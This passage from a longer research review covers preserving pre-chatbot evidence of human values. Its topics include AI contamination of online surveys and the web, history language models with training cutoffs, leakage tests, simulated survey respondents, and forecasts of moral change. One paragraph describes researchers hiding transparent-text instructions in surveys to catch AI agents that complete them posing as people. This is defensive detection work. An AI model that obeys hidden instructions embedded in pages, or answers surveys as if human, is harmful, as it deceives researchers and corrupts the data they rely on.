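Another risk with new surveys is that respondents may have an AI answer for them. Recent estimates of how often this happens differ enormously, partly because researchers have measured different things.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people they had met in person, and kept the five that separated the two groups well. One used instructions in transparent text, which a person can't see but an AI reads and follows. On seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk that they used, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person.

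*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports much lower numbers. Among 5,200 respondents, it found signs of agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform it tested. Two of its authors work for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) points out, though Zhang and colleagues also rated Prolific the cleanest platform. Zhang's tests may have flagged some real people who pasted in text or looked up answers, which would explain part of the difference.

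A person can also answer most of a survey honestly and ask a chatbot for help with one question. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys (2026)* cites a survey in which 34% of workers said they had used AI on open questions. Both figures are for questions that require writing, where people are most tempted to get help.

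*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how often online research participants use ChatGPT to answer. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, with permission, and matched them to 712,930 surveys and other tasks the workers had submitted since December 2022. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that rate hadn't risen in more than three years. Just over half of the affected submissions, or about one in 180 of all submissions, included AI-supplied answers about attitudes, preferences or other personal matters. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots whose records the researchers didn't have.

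Small rates can still do damage. If a share $c$ of the answers is false, the average that a survey reports is

$$(1-c)\,h + c\,f$$

where $h$ is the average among honest respondents and $f$ is the average among the false ones. The error is $c\,(f-h)$, so it is largest when the false answers are very unlike the honest ones.

A British survey shows how this can happen. The polling company YouGov reported that the share of adults in England and Wales who went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and newspapers wrote of a religious revival. CNN's Lamb reports that YouGov later admitted some respondents had apparently given fraudulent answers, and that the Bible Society withdrew its report. NatCen's *No revival in sight* explains that other evidence had shown no revival. If real attendance had stayed at 8% and every false respondent claimed to go at least monthly,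 false respondents making up 4.3% of the sample would have been enough to produce the whole rise. Nobody has shown that AI wrote those answers, and people have long cheated on surveys for the payment.

Researchers can avoid much of this by selecting respondents themselves instead of letting people sign up. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that 18% of 11,114 people who had signed themselves up for an online survey gave impossible answers, such as saying they had visited the International Space Station. Only 1% of their written answers looked AI-generated, although subtler ones may have escaped notice. He considers polls that recruit a random sample offline generally immune to this kind of fraud.

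Contaminated answers are therefore a serious but manageable problem for surveys. The larger obstacle for the anchor is that even a perfect survey would reach the wrong population. If Ruth answers every question honestly and without help in a home interview next year, her answers will reflect what she values after years of chatbot use.

### AI-written text on the web

AI-written text is much more common on the public web than in surveys. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of usable pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for detection software's mistakes. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It reached 33% among pages entirely in English and 17% among pages with no English.

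Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but didn't correct its results for missed pages and false alarms, and they were looking for pages that an AI had written or substantially edited. The figure is also lower because it includes pages published before ChatGPT came out. Among pages published since then, more than a third showed signs of AI.

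AI text has spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 12% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 28% in the least-connected group, which includes most sites for small businesses, local clubs and individuals. This matters because personal sites are a natural place to look for what ordinary people care about, and most of them are in the group with the most AI text.

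This is a problem for undated text and for any country whose cutoff falls in 2024 or later. It doesn't affect other snapshots from before the cutoff. Bestvater's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages even in 2021, but most of those were presumably false alarms.

### What could still be preserved

The snapshots need protection. Libraries in several countries could hold copies and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Survey organisations could do the same with recordings, interviewers' notes and the full wording of answers later reduced to numbers. These records may show why a person chose "agree", which the published data usually don't.

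Much of the best evidence is privately held. Ruth may still have the dated messages she sent her sister in 2021 about their father, and they would show far more about how she weighed his needs against her own than a survey would. People do sometimes donate such records. Sehgal and colleagues began with 767 people who had donated their chat histories for another study, and 425 of them later donated their Prolific records as well. Those people were unusually willing, and messages also expose whoever received them, so an archive would need consent from both sides or a way to remove the other person from the messages. Collection would need to start soon, because people replace their phones and companies delete old accounts.

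Researchers could also interview people who don't use chatbots. About half of American adults don't, and in some countries the share must be much higher. Interviewers could visit a random sample of these people, including residents of care homes, and should ideally start now because there will be fewer of them every year. They could ask the questions that nobody asked in 2022, record what changed each person's mind in the past, and let people explain themselves at length. These people are an imperfect substitute for the people of 2022, but researchers could check a reconstruction against their answers.

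## Building a model of the earlier population without later data

No survey in 2022 covered what Ruth would do if her father stopped recognizing her. A language model might fill this gap by predicting what someone like her would have said then. It would have to be a history language model, meaning one trained only on text from before a stated date. Its makers would also have to prevent leakage, which is when later facts, wording or attitudes get into the model.

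For the pre-AI anchor, the model should ideally meet three demands:

- No later text: the training data includes nothing written after the cutoff date.
- No AI-written text: people wrote all of the training data.
- No AI-era tools or judges: the makers don't use current AI models to select, rewrite or grade anything.

Training data can date from before AI chatbots and still be influenced by AI. Someone might have used GPT-3 to write a web page in 2021, for example. Or a developer might have a hundred real letters from 2021 about ageing parents and ask a current chatbot to pick the ten best for training. The chatbot adds no text, but if it picks too many letters from daughters who put their own needs first, the model learns from a skewed sample.

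### Scanning and filtering

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from English texts of 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

Software first has to turn photographs of old pages into text, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on this software's output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Newer AI-based scanners are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so using them can increase the leakage of later information into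 the model.

The next task is to remove text from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, but dates caused more trouble. For a journal or other series, the date in the Harvard collection may be the year the series began. *Mineral resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume describing the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter, and TypewriterLM could give the year the country was founded. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

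Levine and colleagues had similar problems with their own model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. They used an automatic filter to find documents with phrases from later periods, but when they asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

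Dating is harder still when books carry no dates. For *Lüshi-1840*, a Chinese model meant to be trained on text from before 1840, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty its opening lines seemed to mention. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then had Claude estimate when most of the books were written, using their titles, categories and opening characters. This added no AI-written text to the training data, though the dating relied on a model from the AI era. Some later material remained, including at least four whole books and 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic.

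### Teaching the model to answer

Before training, a program called a tokenizer divides the text into pieces called tokens. A tokenizer built from modern text would include tokens for modern words, so Luo and colleagues built one from their own collection. They used OpenAI's rules for the initial splitting of the text, which are modern but can hardly introduce modern opinions.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token. TypewriterLM went through its texts about two and a half times. Pretraining adds no new texts, so the only later data the model sees is what the filters missed. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions.

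Instruction tuning teaches it to answer, using examples of instructions with good responses. This is where current AI had the most influence on TypewriterLM. The usual collections of examples come from people or chatbots of today, so Luo and colleagues based their responses on passages from old texts. They accepted a response $y$ based on a passage $p$ only if

$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

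where $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ is a short list of connecting words such as "the" and "this". Numbers also had to come from the passage. An AI judge ranked the responses that passed, Claude Opus wrote instructions to match the best 1,000, and people reviewed the results. The researchers then trained their base model to write more instructions of the same kind. An AI judge filtered these, leaving 287,860 pairs.

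The word rule is good at keeping out later facts, but much worse at keeping out later priorities. For example, an advice column from 2021 might tell a woman that she owes her father a great deal and also needs some rest. An AI restricted to the column's own words could write an answer about her need for rest and leave out what she owes him. The AI, not the column, would then have decided that her rest mattered more.

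Talkie's makers took their first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet grade Talkie's answers and trained Talkie to give answers that earned higher grades. Its average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they trained it on conversations it had held with Claude Opus. They acknowledge that feedback from a current AI inevitably makes Talkie less true to its period. An earlier version wrote in lists after this training, as modern chatbots often do. If Claude had also made Talkie more reassuring about family conflicts, that would be much harder to notice than the lists.

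### Testing for leaks

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events from 1700 to 2025. They used Google's Gemini to choose 1,744 events that Gemini could describe correctly, and then to grade TypewriterLM's answers. On the stricter standard, which requires the right year and some further information, the best-performing version recalled 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, or about one event in 1,168. The second figure suggests very little leakage but doesn't rule out more, because a model that recalls only one in 16 of the events it should have learned could also have been trained on text about many later events and failed to recall them.

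Another test measures how improbable a model finds the description of an event. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each token $i$ of the description, its surprise in bits per byte is

$$\frac{-\sum_i \ln p_i}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

The description of an event should be more surprising to a model whose training data never mentioned it. The average surprise for TypewriterLM's base model was 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, a rise of 30%. The rise for Talkie's base model was 41%, even though its training data clearly included something about the 1930s and 1940s. Liu's version of this test compares the model being tested with a modern one. The result rose by 38% for events after 1840, but none of Liu's tests revealed the later material still in the model's training text. These tests can therefore show that a cutoff had a large effect without showing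 that the training data is free of later material.

Attitudes leaked from later data matter more for the anchor than leaked facts, and they are harder to find. A researcher can ask the model about a dated event like Roosevelt's presidency, but a sentence such as "you are allowed to have your own life" could come from 1995 or 2025. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM undetected by their tests.

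Testing a finished model doesn't change it. But if developers build several versions and keep the one an AI judge rates highest, the judge's preferences influence the final model.

### Asking a current model to imitate the past

Telling a current model to answer as someone from the period would be much simpler, but the model may still write modern-sounding prose. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books from 1905 to 1914, giving it each passage's date and up to 20 examples of period prose. A program trained to date texts most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century.

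Further training worked better. Training GPT-4o mini on about 200 passages from the period cost $29.50. The passages covered subjects such as beri-beri, a disease that people then often blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book. They picked the real text 56% of the time, the further-trained model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's answer 10%, and the answer from GPT-4o mini without the further training 4%. If all four had been equally convincing, experts would have picked each about 25% of the time.

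This kind of test would be much less useful for a cutoff in 2022, because English prose has changed little since then. A current model could write a letter in perfect 2021 prose that still expressed the attitudes of 2026, and the experts might not notice.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation with training on old text, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language works from 1831 to 1930. Many questions specify whose view the answer should represent. One asks how the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have described, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu's real answer is that Indians had begun introducing it themselves long before Macaulay wrote about it. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 British government report, gives Macaulay most of the credit.

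The researchers tested models in two ways. In the likelihood test, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the real answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. In the free-writing test, the model wrote its own answer, and Claude judged the content. The scores below are out of 100 but aren't comparable between the two tests.

| Test | Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in a given role | Knowledge and reasoning |
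|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood | Same design, trained on the modern web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Free writing | Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free writing | GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |

Talkie's base model scored highest in every category of the likelihood test. The two models in the upper rows have the same design, so training on old text probably accounts for most of the difference between them. But in free writing, the leading commercial models did far better than Talkie. Even they tended to exaggerate the differences between past and present, such as by putting too many "thees" and "thous" into dialogue or making women too pious.

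The likelihood test is closer to what the anchor's second step requires. To describe a population, an AI has to estimate how common a view was, and a convincing imitation of one worried daughter doesn't show how many daughters felt the same way. But Talkie picked the real answer less than half the time in every category, and Underwood and colleagues don't think any model they tested is yet a firm basis for this kind of research.

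Idealization also needs much better reasoning than Talkie has. Designers could use a history language model to estimate what people believed and a more capable current AI to work out what follows from those beliefs. The anchor allows this because the reasoning AI is permitted to know about 2026. But the current AI might fill gaps in the evidence with its own idea of what people are like.

### A cutoff in 2022

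Most of the practical problems are smaller for a 2022 cutoff. Web text needs no scanning, there is far more of it, and much of it survives in dated snapshots. Several groups have trained series of models with yearly cutoffs. Most did so to test financial predictions, since predicting a stock market crash isn't a fair test for a model whose training data describes the crash.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 1 trillion tokens, about 18 times the size of TypewriterLM's collection. They saved a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The largest 2024 version averaged 58% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding, compared with 69% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of similar size. It came within 4 points of Gemma on one test of everyday reasoning but was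 27 points behind on easy science questions. Kelly and colleagues think the remaining gap comes largely from the scale of training, not the cutoff.

*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents smaller models, with 1.3 billion parameters, that also cover every year from 2013 to 2024. Average scores for the reported versions varied only from 39.4 to 41.8, so an earlier cutoff had little effect on general ability. Each training run took about 2,000 hours on one type of Nvidia chip, which many universities could afford. A series like this would help designers compare results across several anchor dates. *SciTBERT* (2026) extends the idea to scientific text, with much smaller models that analyse language but can't hold a conversation.

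These projects used AI at much the same stages as TypewriterLM did. Yan and colleagues used one Chinese model, Qwen, to choose documents for instruction tuning and another, DeepSeek, to turn them into questions and answers under a word rule like Luo's. Even their pretraining text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages rated as educational by a classifier trained on ratings from Llama 3, a model from 2024. Selecting educational pages probably also leaves out many of the forums and personal pages where someone like Ruth would have written about her father.

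He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, offer chat models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. GPT-3 generated 67,136 of the roughly 425,000 tuning examples, and GPT-4.1 screened them all, keeping only those that needed no knowledge from after 1999. He, Lv and colleagues tested for leaks of later information by prompting each version to complete a list of American presidents. No version named the correct winner of an election after its cutoff. But the 2016 version gave George W. Bush as the winner in 2008 and Martin Luther King as the winner in 2016. When a model makes errors like these, its failure to name a later president does not show that its training data left him out.

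A very small leak can also let in a lot of later text if the dataset is large. The four late books that Liu found make up only 0.05% of the Chinese collection, but 0.05% of a trillion tokens would be 500 million tokens, or several thousand books.

Another way to get a model with a 2022 cutoff is to use one released that year. Meta released OPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters, in May 2022. If a copy's digital fingerprint matches the original's, nothing has been added to the model since. OPT is weak by current standards, though Yan and colleagues found that its 1.3-billion-parameter version came close to their own models on average.

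All of these models learned mainly from English. Most people don't write in English, so this is a larger gap than a few leaked pages for an anchor that is supposed to include everyone alive in 2022. Other languages have less text to train on and fewer tests for leaks.

### From texts to people

A perfect model of everything written by November 2022 would not be a model of the people alive then. Ruth's father never posted anything online, so he would appear in it only through what other people wrote about him. *Chronologic* warns that published writing mostly records the experience of elites, and questions whether a model of texts is necessarily a model of the minds that produced them.

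Such a model can change people's minds whether or not it is representative. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict the model's moral judgments. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The researchers caution that these conversations don't show what people in the past believed.

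Surveys offer a way to check. In silicon sampling, a language model answers a questionnaire as a series of imaginary people with stated traits such as age, sex and education, and researchers compare the results with real answers. Models are fairly good at broad patterns. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), ranking 22 questions by the simulated people's average answers gave roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.71 (where 1 would be a perfect match). But the simulated people agreed with one another more than real people do. The model also got some group differences wrong. It predicted that Black respondents kept their windows open for less time than White respondents, while the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

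Training on survey results helps. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million sets of results for groups in about 40 European countries. On the families of surveys it had trained on, the model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Leading general models did better than the trained model on new questions, the kind the anchor needs help with, but they were also trained on a great deal of text from after 2022.

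A model can match every survey percentage and still misrepresent which beliefs people hold together. Suppose 30% of a country attends church every week and 40% wants euthanasia to be legal. A simulated population could match both figures without containing any churchgoers who support euthanasia, even if the real country has some. This might not matter for an opinion poll, but idealization depends on how each person's beliefs bear on one another, so the model would miss the conclusions those churchgoers would reach on reflection.

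Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this problem. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and find the distance from every real person to the nearest simulated one. Their score is

$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{real}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{real}\to\text{real}}}$$

where $d^{95}$ is the distance that 95% of real people fall within. The lower half of the fraction uses the distance to the nearest other real person. A score of about 1 means that the simulated people are as good a match as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores mean that some real people have no close counterpart. The researchers compared six language models with three simple statistical methods, using American answers to the World Values Survey and to a long-running election study.

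| How the researchers made the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Drawing each answer separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Dividing people into two types, each with its own percentages | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Copula, which also uses the correlations between answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, which ignores any connection between a person's beliefs. Some models produced too many typical people, while others produced combinations of answers that hardly any real person gives. Larger models and more reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting did as well as the copula. The statistical methods had the advantage of being fitted to the same people they were meant to match.

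The anchor can have that advantage too, since the surveys from before chatbots already exist. A copula fitted to them contains no later text or AI-written text and needs no AI judge. It would describe how people's answers to different questions were related in 2022 better than any of the language models tested. But it can't be used to predict answers to questions that weren't on the surveys, such as whether a machine should keep Ruth's father company all day. A language model can, and adjusting its answers to match known survey percentages lowered the World Values Survey scores to between 1.13 and 1.15. A sensible design would use surveys wherever they exist and the language model only for questions they don't cover.

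The most recent models have not solved the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), whose main survey used GPT-6 Sol, reports that simulated citizens' answers failed to match real ones across several models and populations. Simulating individuals from long interviews is more promising, and Park and colleagues have done this with Americans. But according to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park's team acknowledges that simulated people can predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes go together across a population. New interviews would also describe people as they are now, rather than as they were before AI chatbots.

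Minorities are likely to lose most from these errors. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens cite earlier research in which simulated surveys underrepresented minority opinions, and small groups also provide the fewest real answers to check a simulation against. If a model makes 2% of the population sound like everyone else, the overall percentages will hardly change, but the AI will idealize the wrong values for that 2%.

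### Which demands can be met today

For a cutoff in 2022, a base model can come close to meeting all three demands. None of the chat models described here does.

| Model | Later text | AI-written text | Current AI as a tool or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | Some, including the New Deal | Conversations with Claude | Claude graded answers |
| TypewriterLM, chat versions | A little, from misdated series | Instructions by Claude | AI ranked and filtered examples |
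| He and colleagues' 2022 chat model | None found | Examples by GPT-3 | GPT-4.1 screened examples |
| Yan and colleagues' 2022 chat model | None found | Questions and answers by DeepSeek | Qwen chose documents |
| Kelly and colleagues' 2022 base model | None expected | Only what was already on the web | None reported |
| OPT, as released in May 2022 | None possible | Only what was already on the web | None possible |

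Excluding later text mostly requires using dated snapshots, though nobody can prove that a trillion tokens include none of it. AI-written text is also a small problem in pretraining, because the web contained so little of it before ChatGPT. The requirement to avoid AI-era tools is the hardest to meet. Taken literally, it would rule out using an AI assistant to fix a bug in the training code. A more reasonable version would exclude current AI only from choices that could affect the model's values, such as which documents to include and which answers count as good.

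Skipping instruction tuning would avoid many of these choices and might have little downside. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models are better than chat models for simulating opinions in people's own words, but warns that researchers should check simulated respondents against real data before relying on them.

If designers want a model that answers questions, they could tune it without current AI. One version of TypewriterLM was tuned on only 1,030 examples, and in a comparison judged by AI it won 46.5% of the time against a history model tuned on unrestricted chatbot answers. It was much worse than Talkie at following precise instructions. People could write a thousand examples in a few weeks, but they would be people of today, many of whom use chatbots. The web of 2022 is a better source because it contains millions of real questions with replies from people of the time.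 Luo and colleagues used exchanges from the period on a small scale, taking 15 of their dialogues from parliamentary debates of the 1850s and 1860s. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own history models instead of Claude for grading, which would keep current AI out of that step too.

The weakest step is still inferring people's values from texts. Published tests of simulated respondents mostly use current models, and nobody appears to have compared a model with a 2022 cutoff against surveys from that year. Researchers could hide some of the questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, have such a model predict how people answered them, and report the errors separately for small groups. If the model predicted these known answers badly, there would be little reason to trust its predictions about Ruth and her father.

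## Testing the method on earlier dates

Predicting hidden survey answers from 2022 would test how well a model describes people, but not how well it idealizes their values. To test idealization, researchers could pretend that the cutoff fell decades ago. For example, they could describe the values of Americans in 1972, idealize them, and compare the result with what Americans went on to think. Nobody appears to have tried this with idealized values, but several groups have tried it with forecasts.

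### Forecasting an American survey

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, asked language models to predict answers to the General Social Survey. In the largest test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was given results up to 2010 and predicted those of 2024 for 16 questions on subjects such as abortion, public spending and trust. The figures below are the percentages of people who gave each answer.

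| Answer | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are not unsuited to politics | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| Most people can be trusted | 33 | 31 | 25 |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48 | 60 | 68 |
| Abortion should be available for any reason | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| The death penalty is wrong for murder | 32 | 30 | 40 |

Over all 16 questions, the forecasts missed by an average of 6.4 percentage points. A forecast that repeated the 2010 figures would have missed by 9.2 points. The model usually predicted too little change, especially where opinion moved fastest.

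Ghenis reports that it got the direction right in 15 of 16 cases (94%), but the study's question-by-question results mark two misses, which would make it 14. One of the two is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years. Thirteen of the 16 answers moved in the direction Ghenis classifies as liberal, so a forecaster who expected every answer to become more liberal would have done almost as well.

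The study gives two figures for the models' advantage. The figure in its conclusion, 1.44 times, is the naive forecast's error divided by the model's error on these 16 questions. The figure in its introduction, 2.2 times, compares the models with statistical methods that extend past trends, such as drawing a straight line through them, and does not follow from the 16 results.

Both come from retrospective tests, in which the model's training data may already have contained part of the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was trained on text up to September 2021, which could have included the survey's results for 2012 to 2018 or news about states legalizing marijuana. Ghenis acknowledges that much of the 14-year forecast may therefore have been reproduced from training data. Yakura and colleagues point out that instructing a model to ignore what happened after 2010 doesn't reliably solve the problem,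 particularly when the later information bears on a question only indirectly.

A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to predict answers that people gave between April and December 2024. One question was whether sexual relations between adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a range of 66% to 72% that was meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. The true figure was 55%, so GPT-4o was off by 14 points, while repeating the 2021 result would have been off by 7.

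Some of the fall may come from a change in how the survey was done. Interviewers visited people in person until 2020, the 2021 round mixed several methods, and most people answered online in 2022 and 2024. Without an interviewer present, people may admit to views they would otherwise hide. But acceptance was still 61% in 2022, and most of the fall came between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, which Ghenis describes as using the same method. So the change of method probably isn't the main explanation.

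Cohort replacement doesn't explain the drop either, because too few people die and come of age in three years. Acceptance also fell by 10 points among people aged 18 to 29, and it fell in both parties and among independents. Ghenis cites research on backlash, in which a group's gains provoke organized opposition, and suggests that the drop may be a temporary effect of heated election-year politics. The drop came after ChatGPT's release, but nothing in the survey connects it with chatbots.

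GPT-4o was also too confident on other subjects. Across 17 questions, the ranges it gave with 80% confidence contained the 2024 result only 59% of the time. An AI that idealizes people would need to be much better at recognizing when it is uncertain, since under Yudkowsky's rules it should do less as its uncertainty grows.

Researchers can also avoid hindsight by committing to predictions before the results are out. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson did this for the survey's 2020 round in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022). They used a theory about which opinions gain support, rather than a language model. They also made predictions for 2030, which anyone will be able to check.

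### Nine centuries of moral change

A test by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues in *ProgressGym* (2024) covers a much longer period. They want AI to learn from history how moral views improve, so that it doesn't entrench the blind spots of the present. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their respective centuries.

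A set of 5,104 moral questions turns each model's answers into 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gives to keeping promises or respecting authority. The researchers compare two models by the similarity of these numbers, where 1 means that they form the same pattern. They then set three tasks for an AI that moves through the centuries in order:

- **Follow:** match the values of each century as it arrives.
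- **Predict:** match the values of later centuries as well.
- **Coevolve:** talk to a model of humans that learns from the AI's answers, without holding back its moral development.

The simplest method aligns the AI with the current century's values and makes no forecast. Another extends the latest trend one century ahead, and a third fits a curve to recent centuries and looks two centuries ahead. These are the scores for versions that started afresh each century and trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers:

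| Method | Follow (out of 8) | Predict (out of 45) | Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the current century's values | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| Extend the trend one century | 6.8 | 31.0 | 36.5 |
| Fit a curve and look two centuries ahead | 6.6 | 29.8 | 39.0 |

The no-forecast method did best on the prediction task. The curve did best on the third task, but its lead may not mean much, because the no-forecast method scored 38.6 there with a different kind of training. That training was erratic, and some runs damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory.

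The scoring also favours later centuries. On the prediction task, an AI earns points for each century $m$ according to its best match with that century or any later one:

$$\sum_m \max_{k \ge m} \text{similarity}(k)$$

An AI whose similarities to the nineteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9, or 2.7. An AI with the same similarities in reverse order scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5, or 2.0. If the twenty-first century had brought back slavery, an AI that approved of it would score higher than one that opposed it. The researchers say they make no assumption about which direction counts as progress, but using this formula assumes that later values are better.

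It is also doubtful that the models represent their centuries well. Llama 3 had already learned from the modern web before it was trained on thirteenth-century text, and the researchers used another current model to clean the old passages and put them into modern English. When they asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, part of its answer sounded like a modern encyclopaedia: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". On some groups of questions, all nine centuries gave similar answers, so an AI could score well without identifying the century. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' ability to reflect historical trends is limited, and they later trained a second set. Underwood and colleagues found that human readers can often distinguish real period text from the output of modern models further trained on old text.

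Later work has mostly gone in other directions. Qiu's next project looked for a feedback loop between people and AI in the WildChat conversations. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of the field, groups *ProgressGym* with methods that keep AI responsive to gradual changes in norms. Such methods are better suited to tracking changing values than to working from the values of a fixed date. Models trained only on old text, such as Talkie and TypewriterLM, don't start from a modern model, but each has a single cutoff date, while *ProgressGym* covers nine centuries.

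Even with better models, extrapolation can only continue existing trends, but moral change often brings a new concept. Before the 1970s, for example, there was no common term for sexual harassment, and extrapolating from a 1950 questionnaire could not have added a question about it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with this by doing moral philosophy, which would be closer to idealization than anything in their three tasks.

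### Accurate forecasts of changes for the worse

A forecaster in 1913 could have correctly predicted that more American states would start sterilizing people they considered unfit. Indiana had passed the first such law in 1907, many other states followed, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927. An AI that idealized the values of Americans in 1913 might have rejected these laws, because their supporters relied on claims about heredity that turned out to be false. A test that compared the AI's conclusions with the laws or opinions of 1930 would have given it a lower score for rejecting them.

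A good answer can also fail this test. Condorcet concluded around 1790 that women should have equal rights at once, but French women could not vote until 1944. If an AI had idealized the values of the French in 1790 and agreed with him, a comparison with French opinion fifty years later would have counted its answer as an error.

So GPT-4o's 14-point miss is evidence that it forecasts less well, but it doesn't show what the Americans of 2021 would have thought of same-sex relations on reflection. Its more successful forecasts don't show what people would have thought on reflection either. Ghenis agrees that a forecast has no moral authority by itself, and suggests predicting what people would value if they had material security, good information and time to deliberate. He uses the difference between rich and poor Americans as a clue. In 2024, 67% of the highest-earning quarter accepted same-sex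 relations, compared with 43% of the lowest-earning quarter.

That proposal is closer to idealization, but income is a poor substitute for reflection. Richer people also differ in education and where they live, and wealth can give people interests that bias their judgement, as it did with slaveholders. No survey can check the forecast until people live in those conditions.

Forecasts can still test one part of idealization, the account of how people react to something new. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, before COVID-19, to simulate American liberals and conservatives answering questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. In 84% of cases, the answers reproduced the partisan difference that surveys later found.

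The researchers also analysed more than 4,500 of the model's explanations for its answers. Freedom, safety and trust in institutions accounted for much of the gap. This sort of information would be useful to an anchor's designers because it concerns which considerations move which people. But getting the direction of a party difference right is much easier than predicting how many people hold a view. Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the model's answers with what people said later, after politicians and commentators had told them what to think about masks.

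### A test based on people's own standards

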